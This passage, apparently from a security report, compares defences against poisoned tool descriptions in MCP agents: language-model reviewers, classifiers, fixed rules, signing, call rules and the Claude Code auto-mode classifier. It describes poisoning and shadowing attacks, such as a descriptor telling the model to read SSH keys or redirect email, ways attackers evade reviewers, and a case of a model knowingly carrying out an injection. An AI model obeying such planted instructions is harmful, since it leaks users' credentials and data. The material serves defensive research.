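Shadowing is hard to catch by reviewing calls. In Invariant Labs' email demonstration, the false rule was in the descriptor of a tool for adding numbers, which the agent never had to call. A reviewer given only the formula's three inputs would see a request to send an email, a trusted email tool and a clean descriptor, and would have no reason to object. To catch the attack, it would also need to see the call's arguments, which contained the changed recipient.

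Descriptor review can catch shadowing more directly if the reviewer reads all the descriptors together, but the reviewer then has to repeat the work whenever the user adds a server. Comparing 50 tools two at a time would take 1,225 reviews. Putting all 50 descriptors into one prompt would take only one review, but it exposes the reviewer to the same mixture of harmless and malicious text that misleads the main model.

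Call review works better when a tool requests too much access. Access to the user's calendar may be reasonable for planning a trip but not for checking today's weather. Nobody can tell which from the descriptor alone, because the user hasn't asked for anything yet.

### How accurate the reviewers are

*MCP Safety Audit* (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025) introduced McpSafetyScanner, an early reviewer made up of three language-model agents. A "hacker" agent retrieves the server's tools, resources and prompts and works out how someone could abuse them. A "security auditor" searches the web and other sources for similar vulnerabilities and remedies. A "supervisor" combines the findings in a report.

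The scanner found the weaknesses that Radosevich and Halloran had already exploited on standard MCP servers. This was a modest test because they knew what it should find. It also looked for dangerous capabilities, such as a file tool that can change login settings, rather than poisoned text. A list of ways a tool could be abused is useful to a developer, but the scanner would produce one for almost any powerful tool.

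*VIPER-MCP* (2026), which presents a competing scanner, later tested how often this leads to false alarms. It ran McpSafetyScanner and Cisco's MCP Scanner on 130 harmless servers, using GPT-5.4 as the language model in both. McpSafetyScanner often treated ordinary access to files or processes as evidence of compromise. Cisco's scanner combines fixed text patterns with a language model's judgement, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a taxonomy of MCP defences. Cisco's model judged tools by their descriptions and labelled legitimate but powerful ones unsafe. "Harmless" meant free of certain known code flaws, so a few of the alarms may have been justified on other grounds.

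Both scanners also missed most of 130 vulnerable servers, but the flaws were in the servers' code, so this says little about poisoned descriptions.

Harmless descriptions are hard to tell from malicious ones partly because both contain instructions for a model. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (2026) tested DataSentinel, a well-known detector of injected instructions, on ordinary tool descriptions from three benchmarks. DataSentinel flagged nearly all of them, probably because a normal description can be a command, such as an instruction to execute a database query. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 public descriptors and found that about a quarter contained a phrase like those in their own attacks, such as a call for relevant context or an instruction to proceed automatically. A reviewer that flagged such phrases would reject many harmless tools.

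The choice of model also makes a large difference. MCPShield uses a language model to reason about a server at three phases of a tool's use. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş report that MCPShield's false-positive rate varied more than tenfold across six models. Their own CASCADE uses the small 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to review texts that its earlier stages found doubtful. Among the texts on which Llama 3 gave a clear verdict, it recognised almost all of the 1,476 malicious ones but also labelled nearly half of the 106 harmless ones as malicious.

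Agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, are longer than tool descriptors but pose a similar problem. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested Cisco's skill scanner on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills, with and without its optional language model. Adding the model made the results worse. The scanner caught 68 malicious skills instead of 73 and wrongly flagged 40 harmless ones instead of 33. The paper's own system, which combines static analysis, dynamic analysis and AI agents, caught the same number of malicious skills with only five false alarms.

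The following table collects these results. A dash means that the test gives no detection rate for malicious descriptions.

| Reviewer | What it reviewed | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| McpSafetyScanner with GPT-5.4 | MCP servers | – | 43.1% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner with GPT-5.4 | MCP servers | – | 24.6% |
| DataSentinel | Tool descriptions | – | 85.5–100% |
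| MCPShield with six models | MCP servers | 95.3% on average | 2.4–29.4% |
| Llama 3 in CASCADE | Doubtful texts, clear verdicts only | 97.8% | 46.2% |
| Cisco's skill scanner with a language model | Agent skills | 85% | 67% |

The tests used different material, so their results can't be used to rank the reviewers. They suggest that false alarms are more common than missed attacks, at least when the attacks haven't been adapted to the reviewer. The side-by-side test by Jamshidi and colleagues fits this pattern: vetting blocked more attacks than any other single defence but also raised the most false alarms.

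Vague verdicts make this worse. *After the Party* (2026) examined the scanners that check skills for the agent OpenClaw. The language-model scanner labelled 22,862 listings suspicious and only one malicious, which leaves users to sort through thousands of warnings themselves. Against a reference standard, it still found only 61% of the listings it should have flagged. It and two other scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had covered.

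An older comparison is more favorable to language models. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) compared AI-Infra-Guard, a Tencent scanner that used GPT-4o, with a pattern-matching scanner on twelve kinds of malicious server. The pattern-matching scanner detected only four servers, all with poisoned descriptions. AI-Infra-Guard did better because it also examined other parts of the server, but the paper still described its coverage as insufficient.

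### Small classifiers and suspiciously good scores

A small classifier can review descriptions instead of a large language model. Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, trained several to separate malicious descriptions from harmless ones. They used 1,440 descriptions, including 485 malicious ones from MCPTox, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Several classifiers reached an F1 score of 100%, meaning they caught every malicious description in the test with no false alarms. When they also had to name the type of attack, the best reached about 91%.

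Buyers have reason to doubt a perfect score, because all the malicious descriptions came from one benchmark, whose creators had used three templates, while the harmless ones came from code by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft and from other popular projects. A classifier could do well by learning to recognise the source of a text, even if it was poor at detecting malice. Mattsson and colleagues compared the classifiers with fixed rules, so their results don't show whether a language model would have done better or worse.

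Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found this kind of flaw in their own test data. About two thirds of their 5,000 texts were other texts placed inside one of five standard wrappers, and each wrapper appeared only with malicious texts or only with harmless ones. A rule based only on the wrapper identified 72.8% of the malicious texts with no false alarms. On the 1,255 distinct texts without wrappers, CASCADE's detection rate fell from 94.8% to 85.8% and its false-positive rate rose from 11.7% to 21.1%, again counting referrals as alarms.

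*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) compares a classifier with a language model, though on records of agents' sessions and not on descriptors alone. XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, caught 92.2% of the malicious sessions with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. A Qwen language model with no special training for the task caught 73.2% with a false-positive rate of 7.3%. The two figures may cover different subsets of the data, so the exact gap doesn't mean much. A trained classifier may well do better on attacks like those in its training data, but a language model may cope better with a new kind of attack. Some systems, such as MCP-Guard, therefore use a classifier first and consult a language model only on doubtful cases.

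### Call review in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, probably has the most widely used tool-call reviewer with published figures. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that in auto mode, a classifier checks each tool call for potentially destructive actions before the call runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* says the mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans on 14 August 2026. The classifier checks actions regardless of what caused them, so it might stop a harmful call prompted by a malicious tool description, but the published tests didn't measure that.

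gu-log (2026) summarises Anthropic's own results. The first stage of the reviewer wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full pipeline only 0.4%. The reduction had a price. The full pipeline missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data, the share of misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%.

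besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with much worse results. Its 128 scenarios varied how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Of the 253 actions the agent took, the reviewer missed 81.0% of those it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. The outside test used a different and deliberately difficult mix of tasks, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but they show that a detection rate from one workload is a poor guide to another.

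People may do even worse. hyrax.dev's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) reports on an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands planted by researchers, while the classifier caught 89%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, but it fits the common observation that users eventually stop reading approval dialogs.

### How long a review takes

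In the CASCADE test, Llama 3 took an average of 2.5 seconds to review each text on a high-end laptop, and the slowest 5% of reviews took more than 4.3 seconds. In the experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues, vetting added about one second. More thorough reviews take longer. McpSafetyScanner produced each report in under a minute, and *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), which used language models to classify what 12,230 tools could do, spent 75 seconds per tool.

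At 2.5 seconds each, 50 reviews run in sequence take about two minutes. Users can tolerate that wait when they first connect 50 tools, but not in every task that makes 50 calls. A reviewer that takes a minute or more per tool is therefore practical for a registry or an organisation's approval process, but far too slow for checking calls.

### The reviewer reads the attacker's text too

A language model that reviews tool descriptions has to read text the attacker wrote, unlike a signature check, which only compares numbers. This exposes the reviewer to the same kind of manipulation as the main model. The attacker may try to influence its verdict directly or write a description that doesn't look like an instruction. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) tested one language-model detector against several automated methods of writing deceptive descriptions. The detector's success rate ranged from 85%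 for one method to zero for others.

Attackers can also test a description with McpSafetyScanner before publishing it, because the scanner is free to download. When Jamshidi and colleagues altered descriptors by only a few words, the defences blocked fewer of the attacks, but the main model also chose the malicious tool less often.

Developers can limit the damage from a deceived reviewer. If the client accepts only "safe", "unsafe" or a number, the reviewer can't pass the attacker's instructions on to other parts of the system. If the reviewer has no tools, it can't read private files or send messages, even if the descriptor contains instructions to do so. Both precautions are sensible and easy to apply, but neither makes the reviewer less likely to label a malicious descriptor "safe". The second is impossible for McpSafetyScanner, whose agents need tools to explore the server and search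 the web, so it should run on an isolated machine.

A system can also limit what a reviewer's verdict can change. In CASCADE, the reviewer could turn a referral into a block, but a "harmless" verdict took effect only under conditions that none of the test cases met. Llama 3 judged 90 referred texts harmless, and 33 of them were malicious. Ignoring those verdicts kept the 33 attacks in the queue for a person to check, along with 57 harmless texts, which is a reasonable trade if somebody does check the queue.

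*TRUSTDESC* (2026) replaces the supplied description with one generated from the tool's code, then checks the new description by running the tool. The paper reports that this also works against attackers who adapt to it. But the client needs access to the code, which a remote server doesn't provide. The code also comes from the attacker, so the model generating the description still reads untrusted material, although running the tool makes it harder to misrepresent what the tool does.

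### Shared blind spots and changing verdicts

A second model adds less protection if it fails on the same attacks as the first. Suppose the main model obeys 20% of malicious descriptors and the reviewer passes 20% of them. If the failures are independent, only 4% of attacks succeed, but if both models fail on the same descriptors, 20% still succeed. Jamshidi and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their experiment, because their reviewer belongs to the same general class of model as the main one.

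The usual advice is to choose a reviewer from a different model family. Some evidence suggests this helps only partly. Jamshidi and colleagues optimised malicious descriptors against one of three models (GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3.5), then tried them unchanged on the other two, where they kept between 61% and 77% of their effect. The experiment measured whether a model chose the malicious tool, not whether it would have recognised the attack as a reviewer, so the figures only roughly indicate how often different models would miss the same attacks.

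Even a copy of the main model might be of some use as a reviewer, because recognising an attack and resisting it seem to be separate abilities, and a reviewer needs only the first. Shaikh and Montaruli saw Claude Sonnet 5 identify an instruction as a prompt injection and carry it out anyway. A reviewer that recognised the same instruction, and whose only job was to give a verdict, could have stopped the call.

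Recognition isn't consistent either. Radosevich and Halloran found that Claude refused one version of a harmful request but carried out a simpler version after noting the security risk. Verdicts can also vary on identical text. In the CASCADE test, Llama 3 judged 360 groups of identical texts and gave conflicting verdicts within 23 of them, even with its temperature set to zero, which should make its answers as repeatable as possible. *Spoofing the Toolbox* accounts for this randomness by running its detector 20 times and reporting the average, but a client that asks only once gets a single answer that may differ from the average.

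This variation helps a persistent attacker. If each review has an independent 20% chance of passing a malicious descriptor, five attempts give the attacker a 67% chance of at least one success. A client can block resubmissions of the same descriptor by storing the hash of each one it rejects, but a small edit changes the hash and gives the attacker another attempt. Asking the reviewer several times and taking the majority verdict makes the answer more stable, but it multiplies the compute needed and doesn't correct errors the model makes every time.

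### How low the false-positive rate has to be

Like the rule-based scanner that Shaikh and Montaruli built, a language-model reviewer can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that a company wants to check 1,000 descriptors, of which 5 are malicious. Its reviewer catches 80% of malicious descriptors and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. It will raise about 4 true alarms and 100 false ones, and one malicious tool will get through. Only about 4% of the alarms are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

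$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of descriptors that are malicious, $r$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate.

Better detection barely improves this share. A reviewer that caught all 5 malicious descriptors would still be right in under 5% of its alarms. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.4%. Anthropic reports this rate for its call reviewer on real traffic, and every reviewer in the table above has a much higher one.

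Nobody knows how many descriptors are malicious in practice. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, scanned 67,057 servers and found suspicious descriptions on 18, or less than 0.03%. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tool-poisoning findings on 47 of 414 servers, or 11.4%. Both counts come from automated scanners, so they include the scanners' mistakes, and the two studies chose their servers differently. If the higher rate applied to descriptors, about half of the example reviewer's alarms would be correct, compared with about one in 500 at the lower rate.

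False alarms are also less disruptive in descriptor review than in call review. *Parasites in the Toolchain* reports that a person could check a model's conclusion about a simple tool in about 10 seconds. At that speed, reviewing the 104 alarms would take under 20 minutes, although deciding whether a subtle request for data was malicious would take longer. In call review, if errors were independent, the same 10% rate would interrupt almost every task with 50 harmless calls at least once, and even a 0.4% rate would interrupt about 18% of them.

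Jamshidi and colleagues recommend starting with a trial in "shadow mode", in which the reviewer gives verdicts but blocks nothing. The operator counts the false alarms and adjusts the threshold before switching on enforcement. The trial measures the false-positive rate on the organisation's own tools, which no published benchmark can do, but a precise estimate requires a fair number of tools. If the reviewer flags 10 of 100 harmless descriptors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 17%. A trial also reveals little about missed attacks, because real attacks are rare and the ones the reviewer misses raise no alarm. To measure how many it misses, the operator has to plant test attacks, ideally new ones that the reviewer's developers haven't seen.

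## What can fixed rules catch, and what do they miss?

A fixed rule, also called a static guardrail, runs in milliseconds and gives the same result on the same text every time, and no wording in a descriptor can override a match. A language-model reviewer has none of these advantages. However, a rule catches only what its author thought to write down.

Fixed rules, like a language-model reviewer, can run at two points. Descriptor rules check each descriptor when the client loads the tool list, and call rules check each call the agent proposes. A call rule can stop some attacks whose wording no descriptor rule would match.

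### Rules that read the descriptor

Most scanners combine several of these checks:

- A text pattern flags particular words or arrangements of words, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. Programmers usually write it as a regular expression, a compact notation for describing sets of strings.
- A hidden-character check flags characters that take up no space on the screen or reverse the direction of the text. A human reviewer can't see them, but the model receives them.
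- A length limit flags long descriptions, on the theory that an attack needs room.
- A cross-reference check flags a description that names another tool, as many shadowing attacks do.
- A secrets check flags mentions of files or data that hold credentials.

The example patterns in one secrets check, which Xing, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *MCP-Guard*, describe as part of a larger defence system, combine into a single rule:

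```
\.ssh/|\.env\b|/etc/passwd
```

The vertical bars mean "or", a backslash before a full stop makes it an ordinary full stop, and `\b` marks the end of a word. The rule flags any description that mentions the folder for SSH keys, a `.env` file (where programmers often store passwords) or the list of user accounts on a Unix system. Here is what it does with four invented descriptors:

| Descriptor | Match | Result |
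|---|---|---|
| Harmless: gives the weather for a city | None | Passes, correctly |
| Malicious: adds two numbers, but tells the model to read `~/.ssh/id_rsa` first | `.ssh/` | Flagged, correctly |
| Harmless: lists the names of the settings in a project's `.env` file | `.env` | False alarm |
| Malicious: gives the weather, but asks for personal details it doesn't need | None | Missed |

An operator can fix the false alarm by exempting the settings tool. The missed descriptor is harder to catch because it contains no file path for the rule to match.

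Rules can also apply to tool names. Pydantic AI, one of the frameworks in the study by Shaikh and Montaruli, refuses to load two tools with the same name. This stopped all 14 scenarios in which the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, before any model had read the descriptor. Attacks succeeded in 16.6% of trials with Pydantic AI, compared with 23–26% for nine of the other configurations. Shaikh and Montaruli call this an incidental defence. The rule would presumably also prevent an agent from loading tools from two honest servers if both tools were called "search".

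### How much the rules catch

*A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) cites the same study as finding a 22.9% attack success rate with no framework defences, and only partial detection by regular expressions. Both claims are accurate, but while no framework had a deliberate defence, Pydantic AI's name rule and AG2's restriction on calls lowered the 22.9% average. Without those two frameworks, the success rate is 25.5%.

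The rule-based scanner by Shaikh and Montaruli rejected 20 of the 45 attack scenarios. One of its three checks, which looked for instruction patterns such as a command followed by a tool name or web address, caught all 20 and caused 6 of the 9 false alarms. The length check, set at 500 characters, caught two of the same scenarios. The check for encoded text caught nothing, because the attacks used a different encoding from the ones it looked for. Removing the length and encoding checks would have cut the false-positive rate from 7.2% to 4.8% without losing any detections.

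Some of the 25 missed scenarios put their instructions outside the description, for example in a tool's output, where a descriptor rule can't find them. Others phrased the instruction as a policy, wrote it in another language or used invisible characters. Attacks in the study's Unicode category never succeeded against any model, whereas a type that combined another language with a supposed compliance duty succeeded in 66% of trials. The scanner caught 44.4% of scenarios, but because some attacks succeed more often than others, the share of successful attacks it would prevent could be quite different.

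Xing and colleagues show that a high detection score can fall quickly. They first tested six pattern detectors separately, each on the type of attack it was designed for, and they caught 98.6% of attacks on average. Some of these tests were easy. One detector caught 99.3% of its test attacks by searching for phrases such as "fake server" and "spoofed call", which a real attacker has little reason to use.

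The combined rules caught only 38.9% of the full mixture of attacks. The researchers had already narrowed the keywords because the original ones raised too many false alarms. They preferred misses to false alarms because, in their system, a match rejects the tool immediately, while an attack the rules miss still has to get past a trained classifier and a language model. The published figures imply that the narrowed rules raised just 4 false alarms among 621 harmless descriptions.

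Cisco's MCP Scanner did much worse with its language model switched off. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* applied the scanner's ten sets of fixed rules to recorded sessions with MCP servers, many of which the researchers had tampered with. The rules flagged 15.9% of the 731 malicious sessions and 16.3% of the 1,140 others, which is no better than flagging sessions at random. The comparison is slightly unfair to the scanner, because some of the other sessions included a poisoned tool that the agent never used, and it is reasonable to flag such a tool.

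The detection rate was low for two reasons. Of the 82 malicious modifications, 52 changed the server's behaviour but not its descriptors, so no descriptor rule could have caught them. Among the rest, many descriptions had the same meaning as known attacks but didn't contain the exact phrases in Cisco's rules. An attacker with a copy of the rules can revise a description until nothing matches, and because the rules always give the same verdict on the same text, that description will pass every time.

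The results for agent skills depend even more on the test. Three studies ran Cisco's skill scanner without its language model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* reported by far the highest detection rate, *RuntimeTickets* (2026) a much lower one, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) almost none:

| Fixed rules | What they checked | Malicious items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner by Shaikh and Montaruli | Tool descriptions | 44.4% | 7.2% |
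| Pattern stage of MCP-Guard | Tool descriptions | 38.9% | 0.6% |
| Cisco's MCP Scanner | Sessions with MCP servers | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco's skill scanner, *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Agent skills | 91% | 55% |
| Cisco's skill scanner, *RuntimeTickets* | Agent skills | 33.3% | 18.3% |
| Cisco's skill scanner, *MaliciousSkillBench* | Agent skills | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The three results for the skill scanner aren't strictly comparable, because the studies used different settings and different skills. Still, detection and false alarms fell together. The tests probably differ mostly in how often their texts trigger the rules, whether or not the skill is malicious. The 91% figure is therefore badly misleading on its own.

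### Why ordinary tool language triggers the rules

Six of the nine false alarms from Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner came from descriptions that named a related tool, typically to tell the model which of two similar tools to use. Such references are good documentation, but they also trigger a cross-reference check.

Other ordinary phrases can cause trouble too. In the 420 public descriptors that Jamshidi and colleagues collected, which came from examples, documentation and templates for four agent systems, 103 (24.5%) contained at least one of five kinds of cue that the researchers considered risky:

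| Cue | Descriptors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vague language about improving results | 52 | 12.4% |
| A call for more context about the user | 39 | 9.3% |
| A suggestion to proceed automatically | 31 | 7.4% |
| A reference to sensitive data | 24 | 5.7% |
| A claim or transfer of authority | 18 | 4.3% |

The counts add up to 164, so many descriptors must contain more than one kind of cue. Across the four sources, the share of descriptors with cues rose with average length, from 17.8% for OpenAI's tool schemas (the shortest) to 30.0% for Microsoft's AutoGen (the longest). Four sources are too few to prove much, but thorough documentation probably makes a tool more likely to trigger a filter.

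Nearly all of these published descriptors are presumably harmless, so a filter for all five cues could have a false-positive rate close to that 24.5%. This isn't a measured rate, because the researchers chose the categories themselves and didn't run a filter on the corpus. A developer can write narrower patterns, as Xing and colleagues did, but then more attacks get through.

How well this compromise works depends on what the rule is meant to find. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, compared a scanner's alarms with a person's judgement. The alarms were correct 79–93% of the time for flaws with a fixed form, such as a dependency without a fixed version, but only 17–24% of the time for flaws that depend on how the program later uses a value, such as whether some text reaches the command line. The scanner examined code, but the same distinction applies to descriptors.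 A rule can more reliably detect the path to an SSH key than an excessive request for data, which has no fixed form.

### A perfect score on a small test

Alfred and Bob report much better results for their own scan. It checks for attempts to override instructions, requests to keep something from the user, references to secrets or other tools, attempts to send data out, and hidden characters. It also pins each approved tool. The scan caught all 20 poisoned tools they planted and flagged none of the 42 tools on their live servers, even though some legitimate descriptions include instructions to use a tool proactively or not to treat its input as instructions.

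The rules raised no false alarms on 42 tools, but a sample that small is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 7%, roughly what Shaikh and Montaruli measured for their scanner. The 20 detections are even weaker evidence, because Alfred and Bob made the test themselves and the planted attacks probably resemble the ones they had in mind when they wrote the rules. They acknowledge that an attack in plain language, with no web address and no obvious word for a secret, could get past the rules.

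The scan also runs only once a day and sends an alert without blocking anything, so an agent could use a changed tool for most of a day before anyone was alerted. The scan can't reach five of their remote servers unattended because those servers require an interactive login.

Like the shadow-mode trials that Jamshidi and colleagues recommend, the scan is still useful because it shows how many false alarms the rules raise on the operator's own tools.

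### When the description merely asks for too much

One tool that Jamshidi and colleagues used sends company email. Its harmless descriptor limits it to user-approved messages and authorised recipients. The malicious version adds an instruction to include information about the user and the organisation in each message, supposedly for verification.

A malicious request for extra context is hard to catch with a text rule. It doesn't need a file path, a web address, a hidden character or the name of another tool, and a length limit wouldn't help because the descriptors in the experiment averaged 25–40 tokens (words or parts of words). A developer could write a rule against all requests for extra context, but 39 of the 420 public descriptors contain such a request. The rule, like a language model that reviews descriptors, would also run before there is a task to judge the request against.

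However, the malicious sentence does harm only if it leads to an action. To obey it, the agent has to propose a call that names a tool and gives a value for each input, which a rule can check. A rule that permits email only to addresses in the company's directory would stop the extra information from going to an outsider, however the attacker worded the description. It wouldn't stop the agent from sending a colleague too much information, which is usually a smaller problem.

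### Rules that judge the call

There are four common kinds of call rule:

- An allowlist names the servers or tools that the agent may use, and the host refuses all others.
- A permission limit restricts what the agent can do with a tool, for example by letting it read files but not change them, or by confining it to one folder.
- An argument check tests the values in the call, such as the recipient of an email or the path of a file.
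- A destination rule restricts the network addresses to which the agent and its servers can connect.

An allowlist keeps out unknown servers, but it depends on the decision to approve each tool. If an approved tool has a poisoned descriptor, the allowlist still lets it through.

Argument checks have a similar weakness. A host can reject calls that don't fit an MCP tool's input schema, but the server supplies that schema. In the first attack by Invariant Labs, the adding tool's schema included an extra text input, so a call that put a stolen SSH key there was valid. A check would have helped only if the operator had written a stricter schema that accepted two numbers and nothing else. This may be why schema validation alone made so little difference in the main experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues.

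Some software doesn't even apply the schema. Shaikh and Montaruli reported to the maintainers of LangChain, the most downloaded framework in their study, that it silently skipped schema validation for all MCP tools. The maintainers replied that this behavior was intended.

Shaikh and Montaruli didn't test call rules, but their records allow a rough estimate of how many attacks such rules could have stopped. In 742 of the 2,113 successful attacks, the canary server received a request. A destination rule that allowed only approved addresses would have prevented all of these. In another 1,067, the agent put the canary's address into a call to a tool on the malicious server. An argument check that compared every address in a call with the approved list would have caught those too, for a total of 86%. Most of the remaining attacks consisted of reading a planted file, which a limit on file access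 might have stopped.

This estimate is probably too optimistic about real attacks. The attacker's address was fixed and appeared openly in the calls. A real malicious server doesn't need the agent to supply an address, because it receives whatever the agent puts in the arguments and can forward it. The estimate also leaves out false alarms. A strict list of approved addresses would make a web research agent almost useless, because the agent has to visit addresses that nobody has approved in advance.

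AG2 provides some direct evidence that limits on calls can work. Its attack success rate was 4.6%, the lowest of any framework, and the canary received no requests from it with any of the 18 models. The models still proposed the malicious calls, but AG2 rarely completed them because of how it executes tools. Shaikh and Montaruli warn against choosing AG2 for its low attack success rate, because the calls would go through if the tools were connected differently. They also didn't measure how well agents completed ordinary tasks, so AG2 may have failed to complete many legitimate calls too.

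Rules about actions can also be far too broad. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* tested rules from Falco, an open-source program that watches for suspicious activity in a computer's operating system. Every session, malicious or not, triggered at least one rule. Falco's default rules suit servers, where programs rarely open a command line, read the list of user accounts or write hidden temporary files. The coding agent in the experiment routinely did all three.

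Rules about destinations were more selective. Connections to unusual network ports occurred in 13.4% of malicious sessions and 4.6% of the others, but a rule based on them would still have missed most attacks. Call rules seem to work best when the operator writes them for a particular tool and knows how it is normally used.

Even a well-written call rule can't catch what a server does after it receives a legitimate call. The malicious version of `postmark-mcp` received harmless arguments from the agent, then added its blind copy. The copy presumably left through Postmark, which the package needed to reach anyway.

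### How long the rules take

Speed is the least disputed advantage of fixed rules. In tests by Xing and colleagues, the pattern stage in MCP-Guard took an average of 1.79 milliseconds per text on a powerful server, so checking 50 tools would take about a tenth of a second. GPT-4o-mini took 788 milliseconds per text in the same tests, about 440 times as long. Most of the pattern stage's individual detectors took 0.2 milliseconds or less. The slowest, which checks references to outside servers against an allowlist, took 4.8 milliseconds.

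Shaikh and Montaruli call their scanner's overhead negligible. They didn't time it, but all twelve configurations request the tool list at most once per session, so the scan needn't run more often. In the main experiment by Jamshidi and colleagues, static guardrails added about 0.6 seconds to each request, and an allowlist added less than 0.1 seconds. Pattern matching alone should take far less than 0.6 seconds, so most of that delay probably comes from other parts of their system.

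## How did the three defences compare when tested side by side?

In December 2025, Jamshidi and colleagues at Polytechnique Montréal published an experiment that tested signing, vetting and fixed rules on the same kind of attack, first one at a time and then together. Separate tests can't show which defence works best, or what a client gains by using all three. Vetting blocked the most attacks of any single defence, signing blocked the fewest, and the combination did better than vetting alone. Some of the numbers are hard to explain, and a later revision of the paper raises new questions about which models produced them.

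### One kind of attack, five configurations

The researchers created synthetic tools and descriptors, modelled on tools and attacks from earlier studies. The tools covered information searches, office work such as sending email, and system functions such as database queries. For each tool, the researchers wrote a harmless descriptor and a malicious one, with only small differences in wording.

They tested three language models, which the first version of the paper calls GPT-4, DeepSeek and LLaMA-3.5. A trial went like this:

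1. The researchers took an ordinary request and rewrote it in one of eight prompting styles. The simplest style only stated the request. Others gave examples, asked the model to reason step by step or to criticise its own choice, or added distracting text.
2. They registered a mixture of harmless and malicious tools.
3. They applied whichever defences they were testing.
4. The model chose a tool.
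5. They recorded whether the choice was unsafe, whether it was blocked and how long the request took.

The comparison tested the defences only with GPT-4 and only against tool poisoning. The signing defence checked an RSA signature on each descriptor, the static guardrail looked for risky phrases, and the vetting defence used a second language model.

| Defence | Block rate | Gain in block rate | Mean time | Added delay |
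|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | – | 4.83 s | – |
| Signed manifest | 47.0% | 5.8 points | 5.07 s | 0.24 s |
| Static guardrail | 51.5% | 10.3 points | 5.47 s | 0.64 s |
| LLM vetting | 63.6% | 22.4 points | 5.87 s | 1.04 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 31.0 points | 6.45 s | 1.62 s |

With no defence, 41.2% of attacks were still counted as blocked. That figure apparently includes every trial in which the model avoided the unsafe call by itself, because elsewhere in the first version the researchers calculate the unsafe invocation rate as 100% minus the block rate. Each defence's contribution is clearer among the other 58.8% of attacks. Signing stopped about 10% of those, the rules 18%, vetting 38% and the full stack 53%.

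Vetting's 38% is far below the detection rates of 85% or more that several language-model reviewers reached in other tests. This may be partly because the main model had already avoided the most obvious attacks, leaving the reviewer with the harder ones. A reviewer's detection rate on a general set of malicious descriptors can therefore overstate how much protection it adds to a particular agent.

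### How much the layers add to each other

If the three defences caught overlapping sets of attacks, with the weaker ones finding nothing that vetting missed, the full stack would block only 63.6%. If no two of them ever caught the same attack, their gains would add up and the stack would block 79.7%. Between these extremes is the case in which their misses are independent, meaning that each defence stops the same share of attacks whatever the others do:

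$$B_{\text{all}} = 1 - (1 - B_0)\prod_{i=1}^{3}\frac{1 - B_i}{1 - B_0}$$

Here $B_0$ is the block rate without a defence and $B_i$ the block rate with defence $i$ alone. Each fraction is the share of otherwise successful attacks that still get past one defence. With the figures from the table,

$$B_{\text{all}} = 1 - 0.588 \times 0.901 \times 0.825 \times 0.619 \approx 0.729$$

The predicted 72.9% is very close to the measured 72.2%. This is encouraging, because a rule and a language model could easily have missed the same subtly worded descriptors. But it doesn't prove that the defences are independent. The table gives no results for pairs of defences, so two of them might overlap heavily while the third complements both.

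The same formula predicts that vetting and rules without signing would block 70.0%, so a client with unsigned tools should still get most of the stack's benefit. Vetting matters most, since the formula predicts that the stack would block only 56.3% without it.

The layers also add false alarms. In their comparison of published defences, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş note that the full stack lowers task success from 93.5% to 78.4% and raises the false-positive rate from 6.5% to 21.6%. If the layers' false alarms were independent, the rate would be about 25.7%, so the layers probably flag some of the same harmless tools. For example, a fixed rule and a language-model reviewer may both flag an ordinary description that reads like a command.

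A false-positive rate of 21.6% would make an agent frustrating to use. If errors were independent, a task with five harmless calls would finish without a wrongful block about 30% of the time, compared with 71% without the defences. If one call in 100 were an attack, the stack would block about 48 more harmless calls for each additional attack it stopped.

The revised paper also reports an ablation, a test that adds or removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. The unsafe invocation rate fell from 36% without defences to 15% with the full stack, while the block rate rose to 74%. These figures were evidently counted differently from those in the poisoning table, because 74% and 15% leave 11% of trials in which the agent neither made an unsafe call nor had one blocked. Still, the fall from 36% to 15% means the stack prevented 58% of the unsafe calls, close to the 53% from the poisoning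 table.

A smaller case study shows why the defences shouldn't be judged by block rate alone. The researchers asked an email assistant to send an urgent message to the user's manager and gave it a harmless email tool and a malicious one. With all three defences on, the block rate was only 40–53%, depending on the prompting style, but the agent selected the malicious tool in just 7–12% of trials. In the remaining trials it presumably used the harmless tool, so there was nothing to block.

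Asking the model to reason step by step, rather than simply stating the request, reduced selection of the malicious tool from 11% to 7% but raised the average time from 3.1 to 4.5 seconds. A developer could get part of the benefit of an extra check this way, though the case study used only one request.

### Why did signing block poisoned tools?

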